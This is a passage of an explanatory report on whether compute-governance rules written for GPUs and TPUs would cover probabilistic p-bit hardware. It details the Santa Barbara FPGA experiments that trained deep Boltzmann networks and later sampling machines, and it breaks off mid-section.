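# Would compute rules written for GPUs and TPUs cover probabilistic hardware that trains generative models?

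## What compute rules count and why

Compute governance means regulating artificial intelligence through the computing power it needs. A government that cannot easily inspect an AI model can still count the chips a company buys, or ask how much arithmetic went into training. Several governments now attach legal duties or trade restrictions to these quantities. In this report, a compute rule is any law, export control or monitoring duty triggered by computing power or hardware.

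Nearly all of today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which developers train by having very large numbers of specialised chips multiply tables of numbers. Compute rules developed around this way of building AI, and their units come from it.

### Training as arithmetic

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or other data resembling the examples it learned from. It is built on a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable number called a weight, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. To train the network, a computer runs a batch of examples through it and compares the output with what the examples contained (for a language model, the next piece of text). The computer then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, shifts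 each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process with the next batch.

Most of the work is computing weighted sums. Take one unit with three inputs, 2, 5 and 1, and weights 0.5, 0.1 and 3. The chip multiplies 2 by 0.5 and adds the product to a running total, giving 1. It then multiplies 5 by 0.1 and adds the product, giving 1.5, and the third pair brings the total to 4.5. Each of these three steps is called a multiply-accumulate. Each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, where "floating-point" means that the chip stores numbers with an exponent, as in scientific notation. A multiply-accumulate therefore counts as two FLOPs, and this unit uses six.

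A layer of 1,000 such units, each with 1,000 inputs, has a million weights. The weights form a table, or matrix, and computing the layer's output means multiplying that matrix by the list of inputs, which takes a million multiply-accumulates, or two million FLOP. Working out the corrections afterwards takes two more matrix multiplications of about the same size. This leads to a common rule of thumb that training a language model takes about six operations per weight for every token (a word or part of a word in the training text).

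The individual sums are simple, and most can be done at the same time, which suits a chip with thousands of small arithmetic circuits working in parallel. The GPU, or graphics processing unit, began as such a chip for drawing images on screens, and researchers started using it for neural networks around 2010 to 2012. Google designed its TPU, or tensor processing unit, specifically for matrix arithmetic. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the inputs to AI, reports that the five biggest AI chip designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, about half of them from Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* counts roughly 800,000 TPUs shipped through the chip company Broadcom alone in the third quarter of 2026.

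Some compute rules use FLOP, which is a total number of operations, and others use FLOP per second, which is a rate. Operations also differ in precision. Chip designers have cut the number formats common in AI from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI estimates that, as a rough rule, halving the precision doubles the number of operations a chip can perform per second. A simple count gives a 4-bit multiplication the same weight as a 32-bit one, so the unit was already a convention before anyone proposed hardware that works differently.

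### Why regulators chose compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the fullest case for regulating compute. Part of its argument is that, all else equal, the amount of compute behind a system is among the most reliable indicators of its potential impact. Models have consistently become more capable as developers trained them with more compute, and serving a model to millions of users also takes a great deal of compute. A rule that applies only to very large amounts of compute should therefore cover the systems most likely to have a large impact and exempt small developers.

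The other half concerns feasibility, where compute differs from the other main ingredients of AI, data and algorithms. Those are intangible, so anyone who has a copy can share it and still keep it. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues name four properties that follow from or accompany this. Large-scale training is detectable because it often takes thousands of specialised chips in one place and a lot of power. Access to chips is excludable because a supplier can refuse to hand them over, whereas nobody can withhold a method that has already been published. Compute is quantifiable in fairly objective terms, such as operations per second, memory and communication bandwidth. Finally, the chip supply chain is concentrated.

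The concentration of the supply chain is the easiest of these points to check. TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Three firms make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest features on the silicon. A government with influence over these few firms can therefore affect most of the world's supply of AI chips.

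Excludability has been less effective in practice. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip released in 2022. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. The controls still made chips more expensive and harder to get, and Huawei, cut off from TSMC, has had to build its AI chips through a separate manufacturing chain.

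Excludability is the only one of the four properties that belongs to hardware in general, while the other three describe the AI hardware of the 2020s. Training is easy to detect because it needs many power-hungry chips, the supply chain is narrow because those chips need the most advanced factories, and compute is simple to measure because GPUs and TPUs all do the same sort of arithmetic. Sastry and colleagues use "AI chips" to mean high-end, data-centre-grade chips aimed at AI. They list hardware progress among the threats to compute governance and recommend that governments periodically revisit which computing technologies they control. They also recommend leaving non-AI computing out of the rules. That is sensible for weather forecasting, but it works only if a regulator can tell which machines are for AI.

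### Three families of rule

A training-compute threshold is the number of operations used in training above which legal duties, such as notifying a government or sharing safety test results, apply to a model or its developer. The best-known American example, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and at 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) notes that the order has since been rescinded. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵.

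Chip-export rules apply to hardware before anyone has trained anything on it. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. It tightened the rules in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to the H20 (a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market), and partly loosened them later that year. The controls target data-centre chips and leave out most consumer products, such as gaming chips. The United States and several allies also control goods earlier in the supply chain, including lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory.

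Cloud and data-centre monitoring covers access to chips. Developers can rent chips by the hour from providers such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and so can foreign companies that export rules bar from buying them. Executive Order 14110 addressed this with a know-your-customer provision, under which providers would report foreign customers who rented enough capacity for a very large training run. It also required reports on computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. This approach relies on a few companies controlling access to most compute. Epoch AI estimates that five companies held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

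These kinds of rules measure different things. A training threshold depends on the number of operations a training run performs, an export rule depends largely on a chip's peak performance, and monitoring depends on who has access to how much capacity. An unusual machine could therefore be covered by one kind of rule and not another.

### How large the largest runs are

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP to train, the most of any model with a published estimate. That is about 24 times its estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and 50 times the European threshold. When Sastry and colleagues published in February 2024, no publicly known model had reached 10²⁶ FLOP.

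The true maximum is almost certainly higher by now. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and Grok 4 dates from July 2025. Developers publish little, so the compute used in later runs has to be inferred from hardware. In an interview reported by PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman described GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. If each of 100,000 chips averaged 10¹⁵ operations per second for 90 days, which are reasonable assumptions, the total would be about 8×10²⁶ operations.

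A second estimate starts from the size of the model. *My picture of the present in AI*, a page on the forum LessWrong, includes a suggestion that Anthropic's Mythos and a model called Spud are plausibly the first big enough to make full use of 10²⁷ FLOP. That budget would suit a model with about 1.2 trillion active weights (those used to process any one token) and 120 tokens of training text per active weight. Under the rule of thumb, multiplying 1.2 trillion weights by 144 trillion tokens and six operations gives just over 10²⁷ FLOP. This is informed guesswork about undisclosed models, but the result is close to the first estimate. The 5×10²⁶ figure is best read as a floor, with 10²⁷ FLOP or a few times that the likelier scale at the end of 2026.

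Developers can easily measure the compute they use by counting their own operations, but outsiders often cannot. When a company discloses neither the size of its model nor its hardware, Epoch AI estimates the training compute from the model's scores on standard tests, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. This method assumes that models with similar scores took roughly similar amounts of arithmetic to train. That relationship comes from models trained on ordinary chips, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for a machine that learns by other means.

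Compute is also only a proxy for what a model can do, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. Ball argues that the frontier moves so fast that any fixed threshold soon covers smaller firms that may be unable to comply. He adds that many thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which were plainly at the frontier but owed much of their ability to extra training after the main run. Epoch AI places OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3, above 10²⁵, though it calls the estimate speculative. The European threshold would therefore probably have covered them, while a threshold of 10²⁶ might not have. Smaller versions, such as o3-mini, probably fell below both. Ball would regulate the company instead of the model, which would also make the choice of chip less important.

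### Hardware that does something else

Some experimental hardware trains generative models by drawing random samples instead of multiplying matrices. It draws them with p-bits, which are circuit elements that fluctuate between two states. The networks it trains, called Boltzmann machines, learn from the statistics of those samples, so the hardware may perform few of the operations that compute rules count.

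Whether a compute rule would cover such a machine depends on what a statute means by an operation, how an export regulation scores a chip, and what a cloud provider has to report. If the rule missed the machine, how much that mattered would depend on what the hardware can train. The gap would be harmless as long as the hardware trained only small demonstration models, but serious if it could one day train a model that would otherwise have taken 10²⁶ operations on GPUs.

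## How a probabilistic machine trains a deep Boltzmann network

The best-documented case of p-bits training a generative model comes from Kerem Camsari's laboratory at the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB). *Training Deep Boltzmann Networks with Sparse Ising Machines* (Niazi, Aadit and colleagues, 2023) reports training a network to recognise and draw handwritten digits. *Nature Electronics* published the work in June 2024. The network has 30,404 weights, far fewer than a language model has, but the paper describes the training in enough detail to distinguish the p-bits' work from that of an ordinary processor.

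An Ising machine is hardware that searches or samples the states of many coupled two-valued units. It is named after the Ising model, in which physicists describe a magnet as a large set of tiny arrows that point up or down and influence their neighbours. Engineers built most Ising machines for optimisation. They choose the couplings so that the lowest-energy state is the best answer to a problem such as routing, and then let the machine settle. To train a generative model, the machine must instead visit many states, each in proportion to its probability.

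Boltzmann machines date from the 1980s. Camsari recalls in UCSB's *A Probabilistic Certainty* (2024) that their training method was once about as useful as backpropagation, the now standard method, which traces errors back through a network's layers. Backpropagation suited GPUs better, and most researchers dropped the Boltzmann method once the field adopted those chips.

### Energy, probability and the p-bit

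A Boltzmann machine is a network of units that each take the value +1 or −1. Every connected pair has a weight J and every unit has a bias h, which tilts it towards one value. Together they give each pattern of units an energy:

E = −(Σ Jᵢⱼ mᵢ mⱼ + Σ hᵢ mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the state of unit i. The first sum runs over connected pairs and the second over single units. A positive weight lowers the energy when its two units agree, and a negative weight lowers it when they differ. The Boltzmann law turns energies into probabilities:

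p = exp(−βE) / Z

Patterns with lower energy are more likely. The parameter β acts as an inverse temperature and stays at 1 during training. Dividing by Z, the sum of exp(−βE) over all possible patterns, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Two units joined by a weight of 1, with no biases, have an energy of −1 when they agree and +1 when they differ. Each of the two agreeing patterns therefore has a probability of 44%, and each of the two differing patterns has a probability of 6%, so the pair agrees 88% of the time. Calculating these probabilities requires a sum over four patterns. For the 4,264 units in the digit network, the number of patterns has 1,284 digits, which is too many for any computer to sum.

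Sampling avoids the sum. Each p-bit follows two equations:

Iᵢ = Σ Jᵢⱼ mⱼ + hᵢ

mᵢ = sgn(tanh(βIᵢ) − r)

The first equation adds up the influence of the neighbours. In the second, r is a random number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, tanh maps the input into the same range, and sgn keeps only the sign of the result. With an input of 0, the p-bit is equally likely to be +1 or −1. With an input of 1 it is +1 in 88% of updates, and with an input of 3 in 99.75%. The update doesn't require Z, because it compares only two patterns that differ in a single unit, and Z is the same for both. Gibbs sampling repeats this update across the network, using the current state of each unit's neighbours. In the long run, each pattern appears with the probability given by the Boltzmann law.

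Niazi and colleagues built their p-bits on a Xilinx Alveo U250, a commercial data-centre accelerator card with an FPGA, a chip whose digital circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture. Each p-bit has a pseudorandom number generator, a lookup table that holds values of tanh, and a comparator, so the randomness comes from ordinary digital logic. UCSB's article also describes magnetic nanodevices that fluctuate with heat, but the laboratory plans to use those in later machines. Another circuit computes the input from a p-bit's neighbours. The paper calls it a multiply-accumulate unit, after the basic step of GPU arithmetic, but it does little multiplication. Chowdhury, Grimaldi and colleagues (2023) explain in *A full-stack view of probabilistic computing with p-bits* that the hardware stores a p-bit's state as 0 or 1, so it only has to add the weights of the neighbours that are on. Those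 weights are short fixed-point numbers, which have no exponent, so the sampling loop on this chip contains no floating-point operations in the strict sense.

### Updating thousands of p-bits in four groups

Gibbs sampling gives the right probabilities only if connected p-bits update in turn. If two p-bits with a weight of 1 disagree and update simultaneously, each takes its input from the other's old state, so both tend to switch. With a probability of 78%, they swap values and still disagree. Over a long run, this pair agrees half the time instead of 88%, as if the two were not connected. Aadit, Grimaldi and colleagues (2022), in *Massively Parallel Probabilistic Computing with Sparse Ising Machines*, describe the same fault in whole networks, which oscillate and never reach the Boltzmann distribution.

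Updating one p-bit per clock tick is slow, since a network of 4,264 p-bits takes 4,264 ticks to complete a sweep, in which every p-bit updates once. But only directly connected p-bits have to take turns. If two p-bits are not connected, changing one does not change the other's input, so both can update at the same time without any approximation.

The laboratory therefore chose a sparse network. Its wiring follows Pegasus, a pattern D-Wave developed for its quantum annealers. Each p-bit has at most 15 neighbours, and only 0.33% of the possible connections exist. A standard algorithm gives each p-bit a colour so that no two neighbours share one. Pegasus needs four colours, with an average of about a thousand p-bits in each. Four clocks run at the same frequency, each a quarter of a cycle behind the last, and each triggers the p-bits of one colour. The whole network completes a sweep in a single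 clock cycle, and every p-bit still uses its neighbours' latest states.

The network must be sparse, because if every unit connected to every other, each would need its own colour and the units would again update one at a time. Having few neighbours also keeps each unit's sum short enough to finish before the next group updates. As long as the chip has room, doubling the number of p-bits doubles the number of updates per second.

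The researchers tested whether the parallel scheme distorted the samples. They took a trained network of 3,080 p-bits, set every p-bit to +1, and let the network relax 100 times on the FPGA and 100 times on a conventional processor that updated one p-bit at a time. The average state followed nearly the same curve on both.

Counters inside the chip recorded 64 billion flips a second on the Pegasus network, or 15 million sweeps a second, and 50 billion flips a second on a smaller network with up to 20 neighbours per p-bit. A flip is an attempted update, whether or not the state changes. A conventional processor made about 22,000 flips a second with the standard serial method, and 8.5 million when it also used the colouring.

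The comparison with AI chips is much closer. Niazi and colleagues list published sampling rates for GPUs and a Google TPU that range from 8 to 30 billion flips a second, so the fastest reaches nearly half the FPGA's rate. They still claim at least a tenfold lead, arguing that those programs ran an easier problem, on chessboard grids with four neighbours per unit and cruder weights. That argument is reasonable, but they did not run their own network on a GPU, and the newest Nvidia chip in the list, the V100, dates from 2017. A GPU can do Gibbs sampling, but how efficiently it does so on an irregular network remains an open question.

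### The learning rule

Training adjusts the weights until the machine's own patterns resemble the data. Some of the units are visible, which means that they represent the data, for instance one per pixel. The others are hidden, and they let the network capture relations among many pixels that no single pairwise connection could express. A deep Boltzmann network has several layers of hidden units. The rule for changing a weight is:

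ΔJᵢⱼ = ε(⟨mᵢmⱼ⟩data − ⟨mᵢmⱼ⟩model)

The product mᵢmⱼ is +1 when two units agree and −1 when they differ, and the angle brackets mean an average over many samples. Each average is therefore a correlation, equal to the share of samples in which the units agree minus the share in which they differ. The learning rate ε sets the size of the step. Biases follow a similar rule, with the average state of one unit in place of the correlation.

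Two visible p-bits can illustrate the rule. Suppose they agree in 90% of the training examples, so the data correlation is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. For a pair without biases, the Boltzmann law gives a model correlation of tanh(J). The weight J starts at 0, where the model correlation is 0 and the gap is 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first update moves J to 0.40. Since tanh(0.40) is 0.38, the gap is now 0.42, and the next update moves J to 0.61. Two more updates bring it to 0.74 and then 0.82. The steps shrink as the gap closes, and J approaches 1.10, where tanh(J) = 0.8 and the gap is zero. At that weight, the machine running freely produces agreeing pairs 90% of the time.

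In a large network no formula like tanh(J) is available, so the machine must measure both correlations. For the data term, it holds the visible p-bits at a training image (clamping) and samples the hidden ones. For the model term, it releases the visible p-bits and samples the whole network. Each weight update adds the data term, which makes patterns like the training images more probable, and subtracts the model term, which makes patterns the network already produces often less probable. The change to each weight depends only on the two units it joins, and there is no equivalent of the backward pass through the layers used in ordinary training.

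The model term is the hard part because a free-running network can take very long to produce representative samples. The usual compromise is contrastive divergence, which Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2002. The method, written CD-n, starts the sampler at the training data and runs it for only n steps before taking the average. On ordinary computers n is often 1 and seldom more than about 10, whereas Niazi and colleagues used an n of 100,000.

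### Dividing the work between two processors

The p-bits in this experiment only drew samples. A conventional processor, an Intel Core i7 running MATLAB, did everything else. This arrangement is called hybrid training.

To update the weights once, the processor first sends the current weights and biases to the FPGA. It then clamps the visible p-bits to each of 50 training images in turn, and the FPGA runs 2,000 sweeps per image. After that, the FPGA runs another 100,000 sweeps with nothing clamped. It sends back only some of the states, because a modest number of samples gives a good average once the network has settled. A second set of registers copies the p-bits at chosen moments while the sampling continues. The processor reads these copies, computes the two sets of correlations, subtracts one from the other and changes the weights. With 60,000 images in batches of 50, a full pass through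 the data (an epoch) takes 1,200 updates, and 100 epochs take 120,000.

The two processors also store the weights differently. The FPGA uses 10 bits, with one for the sign, six for the whole number and three for the fraction, so its values are an eighth apart. The Intel processor has to keep a 64-bit floating-point copy because the learning rate was 0.003 and a typical correction is far smaller than an eighth. If the 10-bit weights were the only copy, rounding would erase most corrections. In the 64-bit copy, they accumulate until the rounded weight moves by a step. In the two-p-bit example, the FPGA would hold the target of 1.10 as 1.125, and the pair would agree 90.5% of the time instead of 90%. That loss of precision seems tolerable. On a network of 2,560 p-bits, adding two bits to the fraction made no noticeable difference to accuracy, but accuracy began to fall when the format was cut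 to seven bits or fewer.

The whole run took about 20 hours, but sampling accounted for only about 27 minutes of it. Each of the 120,000 updates needed 200,000 sweeps, which take about 13 milliseconds at 64 billion flips a second. Niazi and colleagues attribute the slowness to overheads, mainly moving data between the FPGA and MATLAB and converting the weights between formats, and they suggest updating the weights inside the FPGA. Even with these overheads, the run was much faster than the coloured version on a conventional processor, which took 57.5 hours for 10 epochs with a tenth as many sweeps. At that rate, 100 epochs would have taken about 24 days.

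*Probabilistic Computers for Neural Quantum States* (2025) reports training deep Boltzmann machines with a cluster of FPGAs doing the sampling and a host processor still updating the weights. In such a system, the gradient step is ordinary arithmetic that can be counted directly in FLOP, but the sampling has to be converted into operations first.

### What the network learned

The main experiment used MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, and the researchers rounded each pixel to black or white so that one p-bit could represent it. Another 50 visible p-bits served as labels, in five sets of ten, with one p-bit per digit in each set. The remaining 3,430 p-bits formed two hidden layers.

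Accuracy depended heavily on where these units sat in the network. When the researchers numbered them in order, with the pixels in one region and the labels in another, accuracy never rose above 50%. Scattering them at random raised it to 90%. In a sparse network, distant p-bits influence each other only through a chain of others, and the correlation weakens at every link. *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (Amico, Jelinčič and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chip company Extropic, gives the correlation across a uniform chain of d links as tanh(J) to the power d. With J at 1.10, the correlation is 0.8 across one link and only 0.33 across five.

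To classify a test image, the FPGA clamps the pixels and lets the labels fluctuate for 100,000 sweeps. The answer is the digit whose label p-bits are on most often. After 100 epochs, the network classified about 90% of the test images correctly. To draw a digit such as 7 with the same network, the researchers clamp the labels to that digit, leave the pixels free, and raise β from 0 to 5 in small steps. At β = 0, every p-bit is equally likely to be on or off, so the picture is noise. As β rises, low-energy patterns become more likely and a 7 appears.

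For comparison, Niazi and colleagues trained restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs) on a conventional processor. An RBM has one visible layer, one hidden layer and no connections within a layer, which makes it the easiest kind of Boltzmann machine to train in software. The group also ran both types of network on Fashion-MNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories, and on a small part of CIFAR-10, which contains colour photographs of animals and vehicles.

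| Dataset | Training images | Sparse network, about 30,000 weights | RBM of similar size | RBM with 4,096 hidden units | Which drew recognisable new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | about 90% | under 90% | about 90% | sparse network only |
| Fashion-MNIST | 60,000 | about 80% | 72% | 83% | sparse network only |
| CIFAR-10, in greyscale | 100 | about 90% (on the training images) | 68% | 100% | neither |

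The paper's headline result is that the sparse network matched the accuracy of the largest RBM for MNIST, which has 3.25 million weights, with about a hundredth as many. In the same experiments, however, an RBM with about 200,000 weights reached 90%, and adding more weights improved accuracy by at most two percentage points. Compared with that smaller RBM, the saving is closer to sevenfold. On Fashion-MNIST, an RBM with a million weights scored 85.6%, well above the sparse network.

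The difference in image generation is more striking, since the large RBM never produced a recognisable digit from a label. This may be partly because the researchers trained it with CD-1 and, in a further attempt, CD-100, whereas the sparse network had 100,000 sweeps per update. Decelle, Furtlehner and Seoane (2021), in *Equilibrium and non-Equilibrium regimes in the learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, tested several training recipes on MNIST and found that RBMs trained with contrastive divergence could not generate digits from a random start, even with around 100 steps per update. An RBM that began each sampling run from random noise during training, and took 10 steps, did generate digits. These tests did not involve generating from labels, so they are not identical to the Santa Barbara ones. Still, they show that RBMs can generate digits, so the Santa Barbara result is better evidence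 for long sampling than for the superiority of sparse, deep networks.

The CIFAR-10 run supports very few conclusions. The group used only 100 of the dataset's 50,000 training images, ten per class, because the FPGA had no room for a larger network. They measured accuracy on those same 100 images, so the result reflects memorization. When they also trained on 100 MNIST digits, accuracy reached 100% on the training images but was poor on new ones. The laboratory's announcement, UCSB's *Shaila's work on Deep Boltzmann Machines out in Nature Electronics!* (2024), lists CIFAR among the datasets the group trained on in full, but the paper contradicts this.

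Niazi and colleagues acknowledge that their network classifies MNIST less accurately than standard deep networks, such as convolutional ones, which routinely exceed 99%. They attribute the gap to the network's size, and their tests with smaller networks support this explanation. Accuracy stayed below 50% with 960 p-bits and rose steadily up to 4,264, the most that would fit on the chip. The title of a 2026 paper, *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits*, suggests that more recent hardware has relaxed that limit.

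### Mixing time

The learning rule works only if the samples used to estimate each correlation come from the Boltzmann distribution. A sampler starts from an arbitrary pattern, and its early samples still resemble that pattern. The mixing time is the number of sweeps the sampler needs before its starting pattern no longer affects its samples.

Nobody can calculate the mixing time of an irregular network, so Niazi and colleagues estimated it by experiment. They repeated the MNIST training for 40 epochs with different numbers of sweeps per update. Accuracy was much higher with 10,000 sweeps than with 100 or 1,000, and improved very little beyond that, so they took 10,000 sweeps as the mixing time. The FPGA completes these sweeps in less than a millisecond. On a conventional processor, the colour-grouped program would need about five seconds for each of the 120,000 updates, and the serial program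 about half an hour.

Mixing slows down as a network learns. Amico and colleagues explain why with two p-bits that have a positive weight J. To get from both up to both down, the pair has to pass through a state in which they disagree, whose energy is higher by 2J. The chance of that falls as exp(−2J), so the mixing time grows as exp(2J). If the two bits agree in 90% of the training data, J is 1.10. If they agree in 99.75% of it, J is 3, and mixing takes about 45 times as long. The larger weights needed to fit sharper data therefore slow the sampler, which Extropic's researchers call the mixing-expressivity tradeoff.

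Measurements on larger networks are consistent with this. Decelle and colleagues tracked an RBM as it trained on MNIST and found that its mixing time kept growing. After about 100,000 updates, 10,000 steps per update were no longer enough. Niazi and colleagues made their estimate of 10,000 sweeps at 48,000 updates, but their main run continued to 120,000, so the estimate may be too low for the end of training. That run used 100,000 sweeps, which leaves some margin. The estimate is also indirect because it relies on classification accuracy, which can level off before the samples are fully representative.

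How slowly a network mixes depends on its weights. *Rapid mixing in positively weighted restricted Boltzmann machines* (2026) proves that an RBM mixes very quickly if all its weights are positive and its biases are not negative. With negative weights beyond a critical strength, the mixing time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Networks trained on real data generally have weights of both signs, so the proof of rapid mixing does not apply to them. *Nonlocal Transition Kernel for Efficient Learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2026) still treats rising mixing times as an obstacle and proposes larger jumps between patterns to address it.

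Faster hardware helps less than its speed suggests. In the two-p-bit case, a sampler that runs a thousand times faster can handle a weight larger by only about 3.5 in the same time. Whether p-bit machines can train much more capable models therefore depends on finding networks that mix well, as well as on flips per second.

### A mean-field shortcut

The processor has to send each of the 50 images to the FPGA separately, which makes clamping them one after another awkward. In *Mean-Field Assisted Deep Boltzmann Learning with Probabilistic Computers*, Chowdhury, Niazi and Camsari (2024) tried to remove this half of the sampling by using mean-field theory, an approximation from physics that replaces each neighbour's fluctuating state with its average. A conventional processor then solves for all the averages by repeated calculation, without drawing any random numbers.

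The simplest version assumes that units are independent, so it estimates the correlation of two units as the product of their averages. It misses the correlation entirely for two p-bits connected by a weight of −1. Each is up half the time, so both averages are 0 and the estimate is 0, but the true value is −0.76. A more careful variant fixes one unit at +1 and then at −1, and solves for the other each time. It gets this example right, but a network of n units needs about 2n such solutions.

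The approximation was much more accurate with images clamped than without. On a set of 100 digits, after 100 epochs, the simple version's error in the correlations was about 1% in the data phase and 55% in the model phase. Clamping the pixels fixes most of what surrounds the hidden units and leaves little to fluctuate, but the model phase runs without clamping. When the team used mean-field estimates in both phases, training did not work at all.

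The small errors seem to add up even in the data phase. On the full MNIST dataset, a network of 2,560 p-bits reached about 87% accuracy with Gibbs sampling in both phases, but 70% when the simple mean-field method replaced it in the data phase. The researchers expect tighter numerical tolerances to narrow the gap. They did not test the careful variant on the full dataset because it took too much computation. They acknowledge that models with fewer weights, such as regression, are at least as accurate, and they see the value of Boltzmann machines in generating data.

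The shortcut's mean-field equations consist of weighted sums of fractional numbers, which GPUs compute well, and the authors suggest running the careful variant on GPUs. A hybrid system that used the shortcut would do less of its training on p-bits and more in countable floating-point operations, but the model phase, where sampling is hardest, would stay on the probabilistic hardware.

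## The machines built so far and the models they have trained

The Santa Barbara digit network was as large as one FPGA could hold. Engineers have since built or designed machines with many more p-bits, which get their randomness from digital number generators, from magnets that flip with heat, or from electrical noise in transistors. Some researchers also use quantum annealers as samplers. Most of this hardware has solved optimisation problems and has not trained any models, and the more ambitious generative models exist mainly in simulation.

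### A million p-bits on 18 FPGAs

In June 2026, Camsari's laboratory and engineers at Siemens reported a machine with one million p-bits spread over 18 FPGAs. According to *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits*, it makes 10¹² flips a second, about 16 times as many as the single chip that learned digits. Each weight is stored in memory beside the p-bits that use it. If a connection links p-bits on two FPGAs, both chips store its weight, so they only need to exchange the p-bits' current states, which are one bit each.

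The links between the chips limit the speed. If the p-bits update faster than the links can deliver new states, those near a boundary between chips use old values of their neighbours. When each p-bit updates a million times a second, the links deliver new states in time, and the machine makes as much progress per sweep as a GPU holding the whole network. At three times that speed, it makes less progress per sweep but still reaches a good solution sooner.

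That trade suits optimisation, where any route to a low energy will do. Training tolerates less error because the learning rule depends on correct correlations. The laboratory tested sampling on a smaller machine of six FPGAs, using 14,208 p-bits whose weights all favoured agreement. Half the chips started with every p-bit up and half with every p-bit down, and the researchers measured how long the network took to settle on a common direction. It took more sweeps when the links were slower, and it never settled when there were no links. The average alignment was correct when the links were fast, but the researchers note that they can compare full Boltzmann distributions only on toy problems.

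The million-p-bit machine has mostly worked on spin glasses, which are networks with a random mixture of positive and negative weights. No pattern satisfies every connection, so the lowest-energy pattern is hard to find. The machine also ran a satisfiability problem, which involves finding true-or-false values that make every statement in a long list true. Its best run satisfied 55,416 of 55,558 statements. The six-FPGA machine solved a Max-Cut problem, dividing 20,000 linked points into two groups with as many links as possible between the groups. It found the proven best answer in 14% of its attempts. In all these cases the problem fixed the weights in advance, and no training took place.

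The work gives a fairer comparison with GPUs than Niazi and colleagues could, because this time the laboratory ran its own GPU program on the same spin glasses. An Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation card, made 5×10¹⁰ flips a second on the million-unit problem. The FPGAs reached the target energy 17 times faster but drew 1,440 watts against the GPU's 297, so they used only 3.6 times less electricity. Other researchers have written much faster GPU programs for spin glasses, but those work only on regular grids with the simplest weights.

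Loading the weights into the FPGAs takes two seconds. That hardly matters for a puzzle whose weights never change, but in training they change at every update. The digit run updated its weights 120,000 times, and reloading them that often would take nearly three days. Engineers could probably shorten the load, but the trillion flips a second does not yet measure how fast the machine could train a model.

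The laboratory also projects the performance of a dedicated chip that nobody has manufactured. Its researchers laid out one block of 8,442 p-bits using a standard set of design rules for a 7-nanometre process. They estimate that six such blocks would draw about 5.5 watts, including their links, and reach the target on a smaller spin glass with 24,000 times less energy than the GPU.

### Magnets that flip with heat

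An FPGA uses a lot of circuitry to generate each random number. A magnetic tunnel junction, which is a single tiny device, could do the same job. It has two thin magnetic layers separated by an insulator, and its resistance is low when the layers point the same way and high when they point in opposite directions. Memory chips use these junctions to store data, so chipmakers build the layers to keep their direction. For a p-bit, engineers weaken one layer until heat at room temperature makes it flip back and forth. A current through the junction shifts the odds towards one direction.

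Most prototypes have consisted of separate junctions wired to a circuit board. Yoon, Caçoilo and colleagues (2026), from Tohoku University in Japan and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), built junctions directly on top of commercial silicon in *CMOS-integrated superparamagnetic tunnel junction-based p-bit*. Their chip measures about 5 by 4 millimetres and was made in an old 130-nanometre process. It holds 150 complete p-bit circuits, and the paper shows measurements from one of them. As the researchers raised the input voltage from 0.5 to 0.8 volts, the average output followed the S-shaped curve that Gibbs sampling needs.

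The p-bit worked, but its output fell only to 0.45 volts instead of zero, and the junction needed an external magnetic field to fluctuate in the right range. Most junctions on the chip also stayed in one state for milliseconds, whereas the fastest laboratory devices flip within nanoseconds. The team did not connect any p-bits into a network, so the chip has not sampled from or trained a Boltzmann machine. *250 Magnetic Tunnel Junctions-Based Probabilistic Ising Machine* (2025) describes a separate machine with 250 junctions, fewer than a tenth of the number of p-bits in the digit network.

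Projections for this technology have long exceeded what the hardware can do. Sutton, Faria and colleagues (2019) projected in *Autonomous Probabilistic Coprocessing with Petaflips per Second* that magnetic devices could reach 10¹⁵ flips a second with millions of p-bits. Seven years later, the fastest machines in the Santa Barbara work make about 3×10¹² flips a second and contain no magnetic devices.

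### Noise in ordinary transistors

Extropic, the company behind the *Thermalizing* paper, wants to avoid unusual materials, so it runs transistors at voltages too low to switch them fully on. The current is then so small that the random movement of individual electrons makes it fluctuate noticeably. A surrounding circuit turns this noise into a voltage that jumps between high and low, and an input voltage sets the probability of each. Extropic calls a chip built from such circuits a thermodynamic sampling unit, or TSU.

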